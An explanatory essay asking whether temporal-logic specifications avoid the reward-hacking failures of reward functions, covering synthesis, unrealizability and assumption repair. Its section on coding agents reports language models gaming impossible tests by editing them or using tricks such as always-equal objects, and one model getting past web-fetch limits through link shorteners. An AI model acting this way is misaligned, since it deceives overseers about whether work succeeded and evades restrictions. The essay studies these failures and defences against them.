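# Do Declarative Goal Specifications Avoid the Failures of Reward Functions?

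## What are reward functions and declarative specifications, and how does each go wrong?

Engineers give an artificial agent its objective in one of two main forms. A reward function assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. A declarative specification is a logical formula that each run of the agent either satisfies or violates. Specifications come from formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that programs and circuits behave correctly. In both forms, the written objective stands in for an intent, which is what the person setting the objective actually wants, whether or not they wrote it down.

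Agents that learn from rewards often score well in ways nobody wanted. Some researchers argue that logical formulas specify goals more precisely than rewards do, and so leave less room for this. Judging that argument requires some background on both rewards and logical specifications.

### Reward functions

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent acting under uncertainty as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a warehouse robot, a state might record its position and whether it holds a box. The agent knows the states and actions in advance but not the probabilities,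 so it has to learn by acting and observing, in a simulator or in the real warehouse.

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, possibly with some randomness. To compare policies one needs the reward function, which gives a number r for each action in each state, and a way of adding the numbers up along a run. The total is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite on runs that never end, and it makes early rewards worth more than late ones. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. If the task has a fixed number of steps, called a finite horizon, the rewards can be summed without discounting. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

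Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function both states the task and guides learning by encouraging the agent along the way. Alechina and Logan show how the guidance can interfere with the task, using a boat race example in the course slides *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*. The designer wants the boat to sail laps. The agent gets a reward of 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and a small penalty for moving the wrong way round. It learns to shuttle back and forth on a single arrow tile and never completes a lap. The designer meant the 3 as encouragement, but nothing in the reward function marks it as such. Rewarding only finished laps would close the loophole, but the agent would then get no signal until it completed a lap by chance, which might take a very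 large number of trials or never happen.

This is commonly called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the written objective while doing badly at what the designer intended. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping groups. In one, the scoring rule is at fault, as with the boat. In the other, the rule is reasonable but the agent finds a glitch or an omission in its environment that lets it bypass the challenge, and the remedy is to repair the environment. Replacing the reward with a formula does not by itself fix a bug in the simulator. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as a key issue in training frontier reasoning models also, some of which have exploited flaws in their coding environments.

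### Formulas about traces

A trace is the sequence of states, inputs and outputs that one run of a system produces. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about traces. It descends from Pnueli (1977), who in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* proposed verifying programs by reasoning about how events depend on time. Its basic units are plain facts about one moment, such as "the robot is at the target", which combine through *not* (¬), *and* (∧), *or* (∨) and *implies* (→). To these LTL adds operators for time:

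- X p: p holds at the next step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G p: p holds now and at every later step ("always").
- p U q: q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before it ("until").
- p W q: the same, except that q may never come, in which case p holds forever ("weak until").

The operators can be nested, so G F p, "always eventually p", means that p is true infinitely often. Alechina and Logan write a formula for the boat. Its first clause, G(up → X(¬up U right)), requires the boat to stay off the up arrow, once it has been there, until it reaches the right arrow. Three more clauses direct the boat around the remaining arrows. A boat that shuttles back and forth on one tile violates the formula the second time it touches that tile.

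Verification researchers distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property, such as G ¬obstacle, excludes something bad, and every trace that violates it does so by some definite step, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property, such as F target, requires something good, and every finite beginning of a trace has some continuation that satisfies it. An engineer can therefore prove from a log file that a robot hit something, but not that it will never arrive. Every property of traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, so most useful objectives contain some of each.

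Few systems can meet their requirements in every possible environment, so specifications usually take the form "assumptions → guarantees", meaning that if the environment behaves in certain ways, the system will too. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) gives a full industrial example, an arbiter for the AMBA bus. The bus is a shared channel on a chip, and the arbiter decides which component may use it. One assumption is G F ready, which means that the bus's ready signal keeps going high. If the signal stayed low forever, no component could use the bus. One guarantee is that every component that keeps requesting the bus eventually gets it.

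### Synthesis as a game

An engineer with a formula can check a finished system against it, or have a computer build the system from it. The second task is called synthesis, a problem that the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* describes the standard approach, which treats synthesis as a game between the system and its environment. In each of infinitely many rounds, the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula. A strategy that wins whatever the environment does is a design for the system that is correct by construction.

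A specification is realizable if such a strategy exists. If none exists, it is unrealizable, and the environment has a winning strategy of its own, called a counterstrategy. A consistent specification can still be unrealizable. *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) mentions one that no system can guarantee, because it ties the present output to an input that has not yet arrived.

This standard is much stricter than the one in reinforcement learning. Jothimurugan and colleagues define learning from a specification as finding the policy most likely to satisfy the formula in an MDP whose transitions are random, not hostile. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time may be the best possible under that definition, but it loses the synthesis game because the environment can always choose the cases where it fails.

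The harsh standard also takes a lot of computation to check. Deciding whether an LTL formula is realizable is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n measures the length of the formula. At n = 5 this is about four billion, and at n = 6 it is about 18 billion billion. Pnueli traces one exponent to each of two steps. The first step turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that is allowed to guess as it reads a trace and accepts or rejects it. The second removes the guessing, because each sequence of moves in a game has to lead to one definite position.

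GR(1) ("generalized reactivity of rank 1") is a restricted form of specification that avoids most of this computation. The core of a GR(1) formula is a single implication, (G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ), in which each p and q is a plain statement about one state. Further conditions fix where play starts and which moves each side may make. Bloem and colleagues solve such a game in a number of steps proportional to m × n × N², where N is the number of states and each step handles a whole set of states at once. N can itself be enormous, so synthesis can still be slow. Their arbiter took a few seconds to synthesize for two bus users and 21 hours for twelve, and the circuit for ten was about a hundred times the size of a hand-written one. GR(1) also cannot express everything in LTL, such as a conjunction of several implications of this kind. It is still used, including with learning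 agents. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses it for shields, which keep a learning agent from taking unsafe actions.

### One robot, two objectives

Jothimurugan and colleagues argue for formulas using the example of a warehouse robot that has to carry boxes to a target location without hitting anything. Their specification, in the notation above, is F target ∧ G ¬obstacle. Suppose another engineer writes a reward function for the same robot that gives +10 for arriving, −1 for each step to discourage delay, and −1 for each collision. The robot can take two routes to the target.

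| Route | Total reward, without discounting | F target ∧ G ¬obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps, no collision | 10 − 6 = 4 | satisfied |
| 3 steps, one collision | 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 | violated |

A robot that maximises reward takes the short route and hits the shelf. Discounting makes this worse. At γ = 0.9, with the collision on the second step, the discounted return is about 1.2 for the clean route and about 4.5 for the short one.

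This particular reward can be fixed without logic, since any collision penalty above 3 reverses the order when there is no discounting. But 3 is the number of steps the collision saves on this floor. On a floor where the clean detour is 20 steps longer than the route with the collision, the penalty has to exceed 20. A huge penalty such as 1,000 causes a different problem if every route carries a small risk of collision. At γ = 0.9, a robot that stands still forever loses only 10 points, so a 2% risk of losing 1,000 is enough to keep it from ever setting out. The engineer who writes G ¬obstacle has no penalty to tune. Under the formula, a trip with a 98% chance of success ranks above standing still, which has no chance of success.

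The formula has gaps too. It doesn't account for time, so a clean route of 600 steps satisfies it as well as a clean route of 6. It also can't express trade-offs, such as a warehouse owner's willingness to accept one scuffed shelf to save ten minutes. Finally, it doesn't mention the boxes the robot is supposed to carry, so a robot that reaches the target without them fully satisfies the specification.

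*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) describes two ways of getting a specification wrong. If an engineer demands too much, the formula is unrealizable, and the synthesis tool reports that no system can satisfy it. If an engineer leaves something out, the tool produces a system that satisfies the formula but behaves in a way the engineer didn't expect. This second error is harder to catch because the tool finishes normally. The missing box is an error of this kind. "Correct by construction" means that the system satisfies the formula, so a proof that the robot meets F target ∧ G ¬obstacle would still succeed.

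### The claim that formulas do better

Several groups recommend specifications as a way to avoid the problems with reward functions. Jothimurugan and colleagues call them "a more intuitive and precise way to define agent behavior". Alechina and Logan tell their students that declarative specifications describe the desired behaviour more precisely, mitigate reward gaming, and guarantee that the agent's policy conforms to the specification. Ambadkar (2026), in a thesis summary also titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, presents the approach as a principled alternative to hand-made rewards. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, call temporal logic an elegant alternative.

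They have reasons. Formulas read a little like ordinary sentences, and an engineer can join two of them without rebalancing any weights. Some tasks also need memory. "Go to the shelf and come back" has no reward function of the simple kind, because the right move in the corridor depends on whether the robot has already been to the shelf. (Reward machines, finite automata that pay out according to what has happened so far, supply that memory.)

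Ambadkar concedes that coarse or under-specified formulas often limit the method in practice. Adalat and Belardinelli observe that a verdict of true or false often arrives only when the agent has completed the whole task, which leaves it very little to learn from. Rewarding the boat only when it finishes a lap causes the same problem. In Alechina and Logan's version, the formula generates a reward, which the agent still maximises.

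Calling formulas "precise" is meaningful only if they tend to match the intent more closely than rewards do, or if people can more easily see how far off they are. Being exactly defined doesn't set formulas apart from rewards, since the boat's 3 points per arrow were as exactly defined as any formula.

Four kinds of problem put that to the test. First, the goal may be impossible. If every route in the warehouse involves a collision, the reward function still ranks the routes, while the formula treats them all as failures. Second, the environment may break the assumptions. An implication with a false left-hand side is true, so the formula is then satisfied whatever the system does, and Bloem and colleagues acknowledge that a system from their algorithm can behave arbitrarily from that point on. Third, a formula may be vacuously true, as Alechina and Logan's boat formula is for a boat that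 never touches an arrow. Fourth, people make mistakes when they write objectives, and a good notation should help them find those mistakes. In the experience of Bloem and colleagues, it was immediately clear when a specification was faulty, because it was either unrealizable or produced a system that behaved nonsensically, but finding the cause was "not at all easy".

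## What happens when the goal cannot be achieved?

Given an impossible goal, a synthesis tool reports that the specification is unrealizable and can support this with a counterstrategy. A reward maximiser produces a policy, as it does for any other goal. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, some policy always achieves the best possible score, even if that score is poor. There are only finitely many ways to assign one action to each state, and each of these policies has an expected return, so at least one has the highest. A standard theorem shows that using memory or randomness cannot improve on it.

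### An arbiter with an access signal

Kress-Gazit and Torfah illustrate unrealizability with a small arbiter that controls two processes' access to a shared resource. Process 1 asks for the resource by raising the signal r₁, and the arbiter grants it by raising g₁. Process 2 has r₂ and g₂. One further input, a, shows whether anyone may use the resource at all. The arbiter has three guarantees:

- φ₁ = G(r₁ → F g₁): the arbiter eventually grants every request from process 1.
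- φ₂ = G(r₂ → F g₂): the same for process 2.
- φ₃ = G(¬a → ¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₂): the arbiter grants nothing while a is off.

The specification is satisfiable, because all three formulas hold if a is always on, process 1 requests at every step, and the arbiter grants it at every step. But it is unrealizable, because the arbiter doesn't control a. The counterstrategy is to raise r₁ only at the first step and keep a off throughout. The arbiter then cannot satisfy both φ₁, which requires a grant, and φ₃, which rules out every grant.

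In this case, one fixed sequence of inputs defeats every arbiter. Often the environment has to react to what the system does, so a counterstrategy is usually a small state machine. Kress-Gazit and Torfah note that for some unrealizable specifications no single sequence defeats every system, and that for complex specifications the counterstrategy can be too large to inspect by hand.

An engineer could instead train the same arbiter with a reward of 1 point for each request it answers, minus p points for each grant it makes while a is off. If a never comes on, answering a request earns 1 − p points. With p = 2, the best policy never grants anything and scores 0. With p = 0.5, the best policy ignores the lock and earns half a point per request. Training finishes normally in both cases. The arbiter would also score 0 if there were no requests, so the engineer can't tell from the score that the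 goal is impossible.

An engineer who knows what score success should earn can more easily tell whether the goal is achievable. If the reward is 1 for a run that satisfies the formula and 0 for any other, then without discounting the best expected return is the highest achievable probability of success, and a best return of 0 means that no policy has any chance of success. But a learning agent has to find that value by trial and error, and a long series of zeros looks the same whether the task is impossible or just hard. An agent that learns from a formula has the same problem. The verdict "unrealizable" comes from an algorithm that searches the whole game, using a complete description of what the environment may do, so giving a formula to a learning agent doesn't produce that verdict.

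### Which guarantees clash

A counterstrategy shows how the system loses, but an engineer also needs to know which requirements to look at. An unrealizable core is a subset of the guarantees that is unrealizable on its own. It is minimal if removing any one guarantee makes the rest realizable. The arbiter has two minimal cores, {φ₁, φ₃} and {φ₂, φ₃}, and a repair has to resolve both. Relaxing only φ₁ would leave process 2 with the same problem.

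Maoz and Shalom (2021) found in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* that many specifications in benchmarks from the literature have several cores. Their running example is a lift for three floors. It starts on the lowest floor, must visit every floor infinitely often, and must not move up while no one is pressing a button. If no one ever presses a button, the lift is stuck. The first core their tool finds consists of the starting floor, the rule against moving up, and the requirement to keep visiting floor 2. An engineer who saw only this core might drop the visits to floor 2, but the specification would still be unrealizable because the lift must also visit floor 3. The specification has six cores, and only the rule against moving up without a request is in all of them. Maoz and Shalom point out that weakening a single guarantee can make a specification realizable only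 if that guarantee is in all the cores.

In the arbiter, the lock (φ₃) is the only guarantee in both cores, so relaxing it is the only way to repair the specification by changing one guarantee. If the lock protects something, this is the change an engineer should be most reluctant to make. A core identifies which guarantees conflict, but not which of them matters more.

### Two repairs, and who moves first

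Kress-Gazit and Torfah give two repairs that leave the lock alone. One weakens the promises to the processes:

G(r₁ → (¬a ∨ g₂) W g₁) and G(r₂ → (¬a ∨ g₁) W g₂)

After process 1 makes a request, a must now be off or process 2 must have the resource at every step before process 1 gets its grant. Because the formula uses the weak until operator W, process 1 may wait forever if a never comes on. The other repair leaves φ₁ and φ₂ unchanged and adds the assumption G F a, which means that a comes on infinitely often.

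Whether these repairs work depends on the order of moves. Under the convention Kress-Gazit and Torfah adopt, the system moves first in each round, so the arbiter must decide on a grant before it knows whether a is on. Neither repair then succeeds, because the environment can turn a off in exactly the rounds in which the arbiter grants something and leave it on in all the others. An arbiter that ever grants anything breaks φ₃. An arbiter that never grants anything sees a on at every step, so the assumption G F a holds and the arbiter breaks even the weakened promise to the waiting process. If the hardware instead lets a grant depend on the access signal from the same clock tick, the arbiter can see a before it chooses. It can then answer outstanding requests in the rounds when a is on, and either repair makes the specification realizable.

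The weakened promises are also weaker than they look. An arbiter that grants process 2 whenever a is on and never grants process 1 satisfies both formulas, because at every step of process 1's wait either a is off or process 2 has the resource. The original φ₁ rules this arbiter out. An engineer who relaxes the formula just enough to make it realizable can therefore lose a promise that the arbiter could have kept in any environment where a keeps coming on.

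Adding G F a loses nothing of that kind, but it makes every promise conditional on a fact about the world.

### Assumptions found by machine

An engineer can guess the missing assumption for two processes and one lock, but this is harder for larger specifications, and researchers have automated the search. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) start from an unrealizable specification φ and compute an assumption ψ such that ψ → φ is realizable. They require ψ to restrict only the environment, meaning that the environment can satisfy it whatever the system does. They also want ψ to be as weak as possible, so that the resulting system works in as many environments as possible.

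Their algorithm works on the graph of the synthesis game, where each edge is a move. It first forbids a minimal set of environment moves, which is a safety assumption. Then it places fairness conditions on some of the remaining moves, which means that if the environment can make such a move infinitely often, it must do so infinitely often. For the arbiter, a fairness condition on the moves that turn a on is enough. Finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, so the algorithm instead finds a set from which it can't remove any move.

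"As weak as possible" is hard to define. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example from their own attempts to specify hardware. A system receives the signals req and cancel and controls the signal grant. It must answer every request with a grant at some later step, G(req → X F grant), and it must keep grant low in the step after any cancel or grant, G((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant). The environment can win by cancelling at every step. There are four natural assumptions to consider.

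| Added assumption | Effect |
|---|---|
| G ¬cancel | Realizable, but the synthesized system simply ignores cancel |
| G F ¬cancel | Realizable, but the environment must keep pausing its cancels even when there are no requests |
| G(req → F ¬cancel) | Still unrealizable when the system moves first |
| G(req → X F ¬cancel) | Realizable |

The last two formulas differ only in whether the pause in cancelling may fall in the same step as the request. If it may, the environment can put the pause where the system has no time to use it. Infinitely many formulas between these two would also suffice, so an algorithm has no single weakest assumption to find.

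This method outputs an automaton. In *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) consider this a drawback because the automaton may not translate into an LTL formula, can be difficult for a user to understand, and may not match what the designer had in mind. They instead extract short assumptions from counterstrategies. Their program computes a counterstrategy, finds simple formulas that hold on every run of it, and negates them. Adding any one of the negated formulas as an assumption rules out that counterstrategy. The program then checks the specification again and, if the environment still wins, repeats the process with the new counterstrategy.

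They try this on a close variant of the example above, in which a client sends requests and "clear" signals and the system must infinitely often issue a grant together with a "valid" signal. Valid must stay low whenever clear is high. The first counterstrategy keeps both request and clear high forever. One candidate assumption that excludes it is G F ¬request, but the environment can still win by holding clear high and varying only the requests, because the assumption doesn't restrict clear, which is the signal that keeps valid low.

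*Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019) uses the same protocol, with G F ¬request already assumed. An existing method adds G F ¬clear, which isn't enough, and then G(¬valid → X ¬clear), which makes the specification realizable. The second addition would have sufficed without the first, but the method only adds assumptions, so it never removes G F ¬clear. The paper gives an algorithm that drops an assumption once the others exclude every counterstrategy it was added to exclude. Shorter lists are easier to read, and each surplus assumption shrinks the set of environments in which the system's guarantees apply.

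None of this shows whether the assumption is true. G(¬valid → X ¬clear) means that the client never sends clear right after a step without valid data, and a real client might do that. Alur and colleagues rely on the user to check, by picking the variables that may appear in candidate assumptions and approving or rejecting each candidate. Their program filters out assumptions that contradict the existing ones. Without this filter, it could return the assumption "false", which makes any specification trivially realizable. But the filter can't catch an assumption that some environments satisfy and the actual one doesn't.

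"Make the specification realizable" is, in effect, itself a written objective standing in for an intent, and a search program can meet it in unhelpful ways. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn that engineers may choose assumptions mainly to make a specification realizable, and only secondarily to describe the environment. Their example is the same arbiter, with an extra rule that it never grants both processes at once. The engineer makes the specification realizable by assuming G a, which means that access is never off. In operation, access goes off at the first step, and from then on the specification guarantees nothing.

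They then describe how an earlier automatic repair method handled this. It deleted both the assumption that a is always on and φ₃, the lock. The repaired specification is realizable, but a no longer affects the arbiter. Both minimal cores contain the lock, so deleting it is the easiest repair. Georgescu and colleagues show that weakening the assumption to G F a would have preserved every guarantee. Weakening it to G((g₁ ∨ g₂) → a) would have done so too. That version allows access to be off only while neither process holds a grant, although an arbiter could make the assumption false itself by granting while a is off.

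### Trying without a guarantee of success

A goal is unrealizable if no strategy can achieve it in every possible environment. The arbiter could still do its job perfectly well in most real environments, and an engineer may prefer an arbiter that tries to having none. Chatterjee and colleagues mention earlier work on best-effort strategies, which keep the goal unchanged and do as well as a player can without being sure of winning.

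The definitions compare strategies across all environments. One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds in every environment where the other succeeds. A strategy is *dominant* if it dominates all the others. It is *admissible* if no other strategy dominates it while also succeeding in some environment where it fails. For goals in temporal logic, "best-effort" usually means the same as "admissible". If the specification is realizable, the admissible strategies are exactly the winning ones, so admissibility differs from winning only when no winning strategy exists.

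Suppose the arbiter has its original three guarantees and can observe a before it grants. A passive arbiter, which never grants anything, succeeds only in environments where no requests arrive. A prompt arbiter, which grants each outstanding request as soon as a is on, succeeds in those environments and in every environment where access comes back after each request. The passive arbiter is therefore not admissible. The prompt arbiter is admissible, and it obeys the lock in every environment.

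The prompt arbiter isn't dominant. An environment could respond to an immediate grant by sending a new request and turning access off for good, but leave access on if the arbiter waits one step. In that environment, waiting succeeds and granting immediately fails. If the inputs don't depend on what the arbiter does, this can't happen, and the prompt arbiter is dominant. Every LTL goal has an admissible strategy, but it may not have a dominant one.

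A best-effort strategy needs no added assumption, so it avoids the arbitrary behaviour that a false assumption permits. But a prompt arbiter whose access signal never comes on will wait forever, and no one will learn that anything is wrong unless someone also runs the realizability check. Best effort also gives no partial credit. If every route in the warehouse involves a collision, every strategy fails in every environment, so every strategy is admissible, including standing still and knocking over every shelf. When a goal is impossible but something still has to be done, a reward function is more useful because it ranks outcomes instead of only marking them as pass or fail.

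### Coding agents given impossible tasks

Language models that write code get their objectives partly as prose and partly as pass-or-fail tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied what these models do when the two conflict. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects) and 103 from LiveCodeBench (programming-contest problems) and had a language model corrupt the tests. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, so a correct program fails. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require contradictory results, such as f(2) = 4 and f(2) = 5. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that the known correct solution failed the corrupted tests.

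The agents had explicit instructions to follow the prose description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Since an honest solution can't pass the tests, the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate, and the ideal score is 0%.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, o3 cheated 49% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. The models cheated much less on the contest problems, with GPT-5 cheating on 2.9% of the one-off version. Stronger models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) gives a cheating rate of 81% on SWE-bench for the later GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't describe how the rate was measured, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's.

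Many agents edited the tests, while others passed without changing them. One test required an error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that counts as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted how often the test had called a function and returned a different answer on the second call.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Wording.** On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. On SWE-bench the wording mattered less, with 66% under a looser prompt and 54% under the strict one.
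- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents then did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and blocked edits, though not the other tricks.
- **A way out.** In the standard setting, an agent that failed the tests received feedback and had to continue. When the researchers let agents end the run by submitting a flag for human intervention, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

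Pass/fail tests are closer to a specification than to a graded reward, but the agents still cheated on them. The OpenAI models cheated less when they had a legitimate way to answer "this can't be done", which a synthesis tool has built in. The result for Claude Opus 4.1 shows that offering this answer isn't always enough. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases outside benchmarks where Claude worked around restrictions when it could have stopped. For instance, it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool.

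### Proving the conflict before the agent starts

When an agent flags a conflict, it is only giving its opinion, and work has already begun. Biyani and Dvijotham's SpecGuard system checks for conflicts beforehand, much as a realizability check precedes synthesis. It uses Lean, a programming language with a small trusted kernel that checks proofs mechanically.

Three language-model agents divide the work. The first reads the task description and the code and writes a Lean program that computes the intended behaviour. It does not see the tests, because it might copy an error from a corrupted test into its program. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without judging or correcting them. A third writes a connector, which runs the Lean program on each test's inputs and compares the result with what the test requires.

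One of the tasks concerns a date function in the web framework Django that should print years with four digits. The corrupted test demands "001" for the year 1. The generated program pads the year with zeros to four places and gives "0001". Lean then proves, by direct calculation, that the connector covers every test and that at least one fails. It follows that no implementation f can agree with both translations:

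¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

That proof is the certificate, and anyone can recheck it without trusting the models that produced it.

Biyani and Dvijotham ran SpecGuard with four models on 349 SWE-bench tasks with corrupted tests. Claude Fable 5 had the highest detection rate, 72.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest certification rate, 51.1%. Uncertified detections rest on running the generated program, without a complete proof. Using GPT-5.6 Sol for both, they also compared SpecGuard with a plain model judge, which reads the code and tests and takes the majority of five judgments.

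| Outcome | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found, corrupted tasks | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict missed (task declared sound) | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm, uncorrupted tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The drop in misses from 39.8% to 8.1% overstates the improvement, because SpecGuard found slightly fewer conflicts than the judge and abstained on about a third of the tasks. If a team let its agents proceed on inconclusive results, they would go ahead with 43% of the corrupted tasks, more than with the judge. If the team stopped them instead, it would catch about 92% of the corrupted tasks but also hold back roughly 24% of the sound ones. SpecGuard's advantage is that it reports when a result is inconclusive, whereas the judge approved every task whose conflict it missed.

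Some abstentions are correct. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the corrupted test concerns behaviour that the description never mentions, so the description doesn't determine the right answer. Of the 22 real test conflicts that Biyani and Dvijotham collected from GitHub, SpecGuard certified eight, found one more by running the generated program, abstained on twelve and wrongly cleared one.

A certificate proves that two pieces of Lean code are incompatible. It does not prove that the first captures the description, that the second captures the tests, or that the connector correctly matches the two. An annotator experienced in Lean examined 60 certificates, 15 from each model, and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 30 from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were faithful. The sample came only from tasks that really were broken, so it doesn't measure how often certificates are wrongly issued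 against sound tasks.

One certificate shows that a proof can be valid without addressing what the test requires. A corrupted test for the plotting library Matplotlib required that saving a figure raise an error, although under the description it should not. The Lean program could not represent errors, so the connector returned "fails" without checking that requirement. The kernel accepted the proof, and the verdict was right, but it would have accepted the same proof whatever the test required.

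SpecGuard also treats the description as the authority. If the mistake is in the description, the test may match the intent, but the certificate shows only that the description and the test disagree.

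## What happens when the environment does not behave as assumed?

The arbiter answers every request as long as access keeps returning, which is the assumption G F a. If access goes off for good, the assumption is false, and the specification, read as a plain implication, permits the arbiter to grant nothing, grant everything, or ignore the lock.

A specification can require a system to meet its goal only if the environment behaves as assumed. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) argues that this is a poor account of what anyone wants from a system. The paper compares such a specification to a coach's promise to the team's owners that the team will win, provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

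They rank the four possible outcomes in several ways. In the table below, higher numbers are better and are comparable only within a column.

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Plain implication | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold | hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| fail | hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| fail | fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hold | fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Ordinary synthesis requires only that the system keep its guarantees if the environment meets the assumptions. This treats three of the four possible outcomes as equally good, including the one in which the environment violates the assumptions and the system breaks its guarantees. The error-resilient ranking favors outcomes in which the system keeps its guarantees, whether or not the assumptions hold. The cooperative ranking suits an environment that is part of the product, such as the other components on a chip. It ranks failure by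 both the environment and the system lowest, below failure by the system alone.

Bloem and colleagues list four aims for a good system:

- *Be correct*: keep the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.
- *Don't be lazy*: keep them as well as possible when the assumptions fail.
- *Never give up*: if no strategy can force success, still try, because the environment may not do its worst.
- *Cooperate*: where possible, allow or help the environment to keep the assumptions.

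The plain implication meets only the first aim, and none of the approaches surveyed met all four. Best-effort strategies serve the third aim. The other two matter because an assumption can fail by accident or because the system makes it fail.

### A system that breaks its own assumptions

Bloem and colleagues give a specification with one input, the request r, and one output, the grant g:

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

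The assumptions are that requests never stop coming, and that after each request the environment waits for a grant before requesting again. The guarantee is that every request gets a grant at the next step. A system that never grants anything looks like a clear failure, but it satisfies the formula:

1. If no request ever comes, G F r is false.
2. If a request comes at step t, the second assumption requires r to stay low from step t + 1 until there is a grant. No grant ever comes, so r has to stay low forever.
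3. If the environment does keep r low forever, G F r is false. If it requests again, the second assumption is false.

The left-hand side is false in every case, so the formula is true even though the system broke its guarantee at step t + 1. The specification didn't need these assumptions, because a system that keeps g high at every step satisfies G(r → X g) in any environment. Adding them only let the synthesis tool satisfy the formula without keeping the guarantee.

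GR(1) tools block this by reading the implication more strictly. Georgescu and colleagues write out the strict version. Without the conditions on the starting state, it is:

G(H ρᵉ → ρˢ) ∧ (G ρᵉ → ((G F e₁ ∧ … ∧ G F eₘ) → (G F s₁ ∧ … ∧ G F sₙ)))

Here ρᵉ and ρˢ are the safety rules for the environment and the system, the e's and s's are their liveness conditions, and H ρᵉ means that ρᵉ has held at every earlier step. The first half requires the system to keep its safety rules for as long as the environment has kept its own, so the system can't break a rule now on the grounds that an assumption will fail later.

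The silent system loses under this reading because it withholds the grant at step t + 1, which breaks the safety rule G(r → X g). An environment that sends no request at that step has kept all its safety rules so far. The assumption G F r doesn't excuse the violation either, because a liveness assumption never fails at a definite step.

If the guarantee is instead G(r → F g), the grant may come at any later step, so the silent system no longer breaks its guarantee at a definite step. The environment must still either repeat the request, which breaks a safety rule, or stay quiet forever, which breaks G F r. Either way, the system no longer has to grant the request, so the silent system wins even under the strict reading.

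Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found a synthesis tool doing this. Their example is a maze with two rows of three cells, where walls block movement between the rows except in the middle column. A robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right cells. A moving obstacle shares the maze, and the specification assumes that it keeps visiting the other two corners. Under this assumption, the obstacle must keep clearing the middle column, so the robot can succeed with the sensible strategy of waiting for it to pass and then crossing.

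The GR(1) tool slugs produced a different strategy, in which the robot waits until the obstacle has gone up, then moves into the lower left cell and stays there forever. The obstacle can never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to do anything. If the obstacle is slow to move at the start, the robot stays in the middle column instead, with the same effect.

The standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy for every maze in which the robot could block. Blocking strategies were also much smaller than non-blocking ones, with 10 states compared to 46 in the original maze, and 64 compared to 5,799 when each side had 20 goals. Synthesis algorithms are not designed to find blocking strategies in particular, but in these mazes blocking is much simpler than doing the task.

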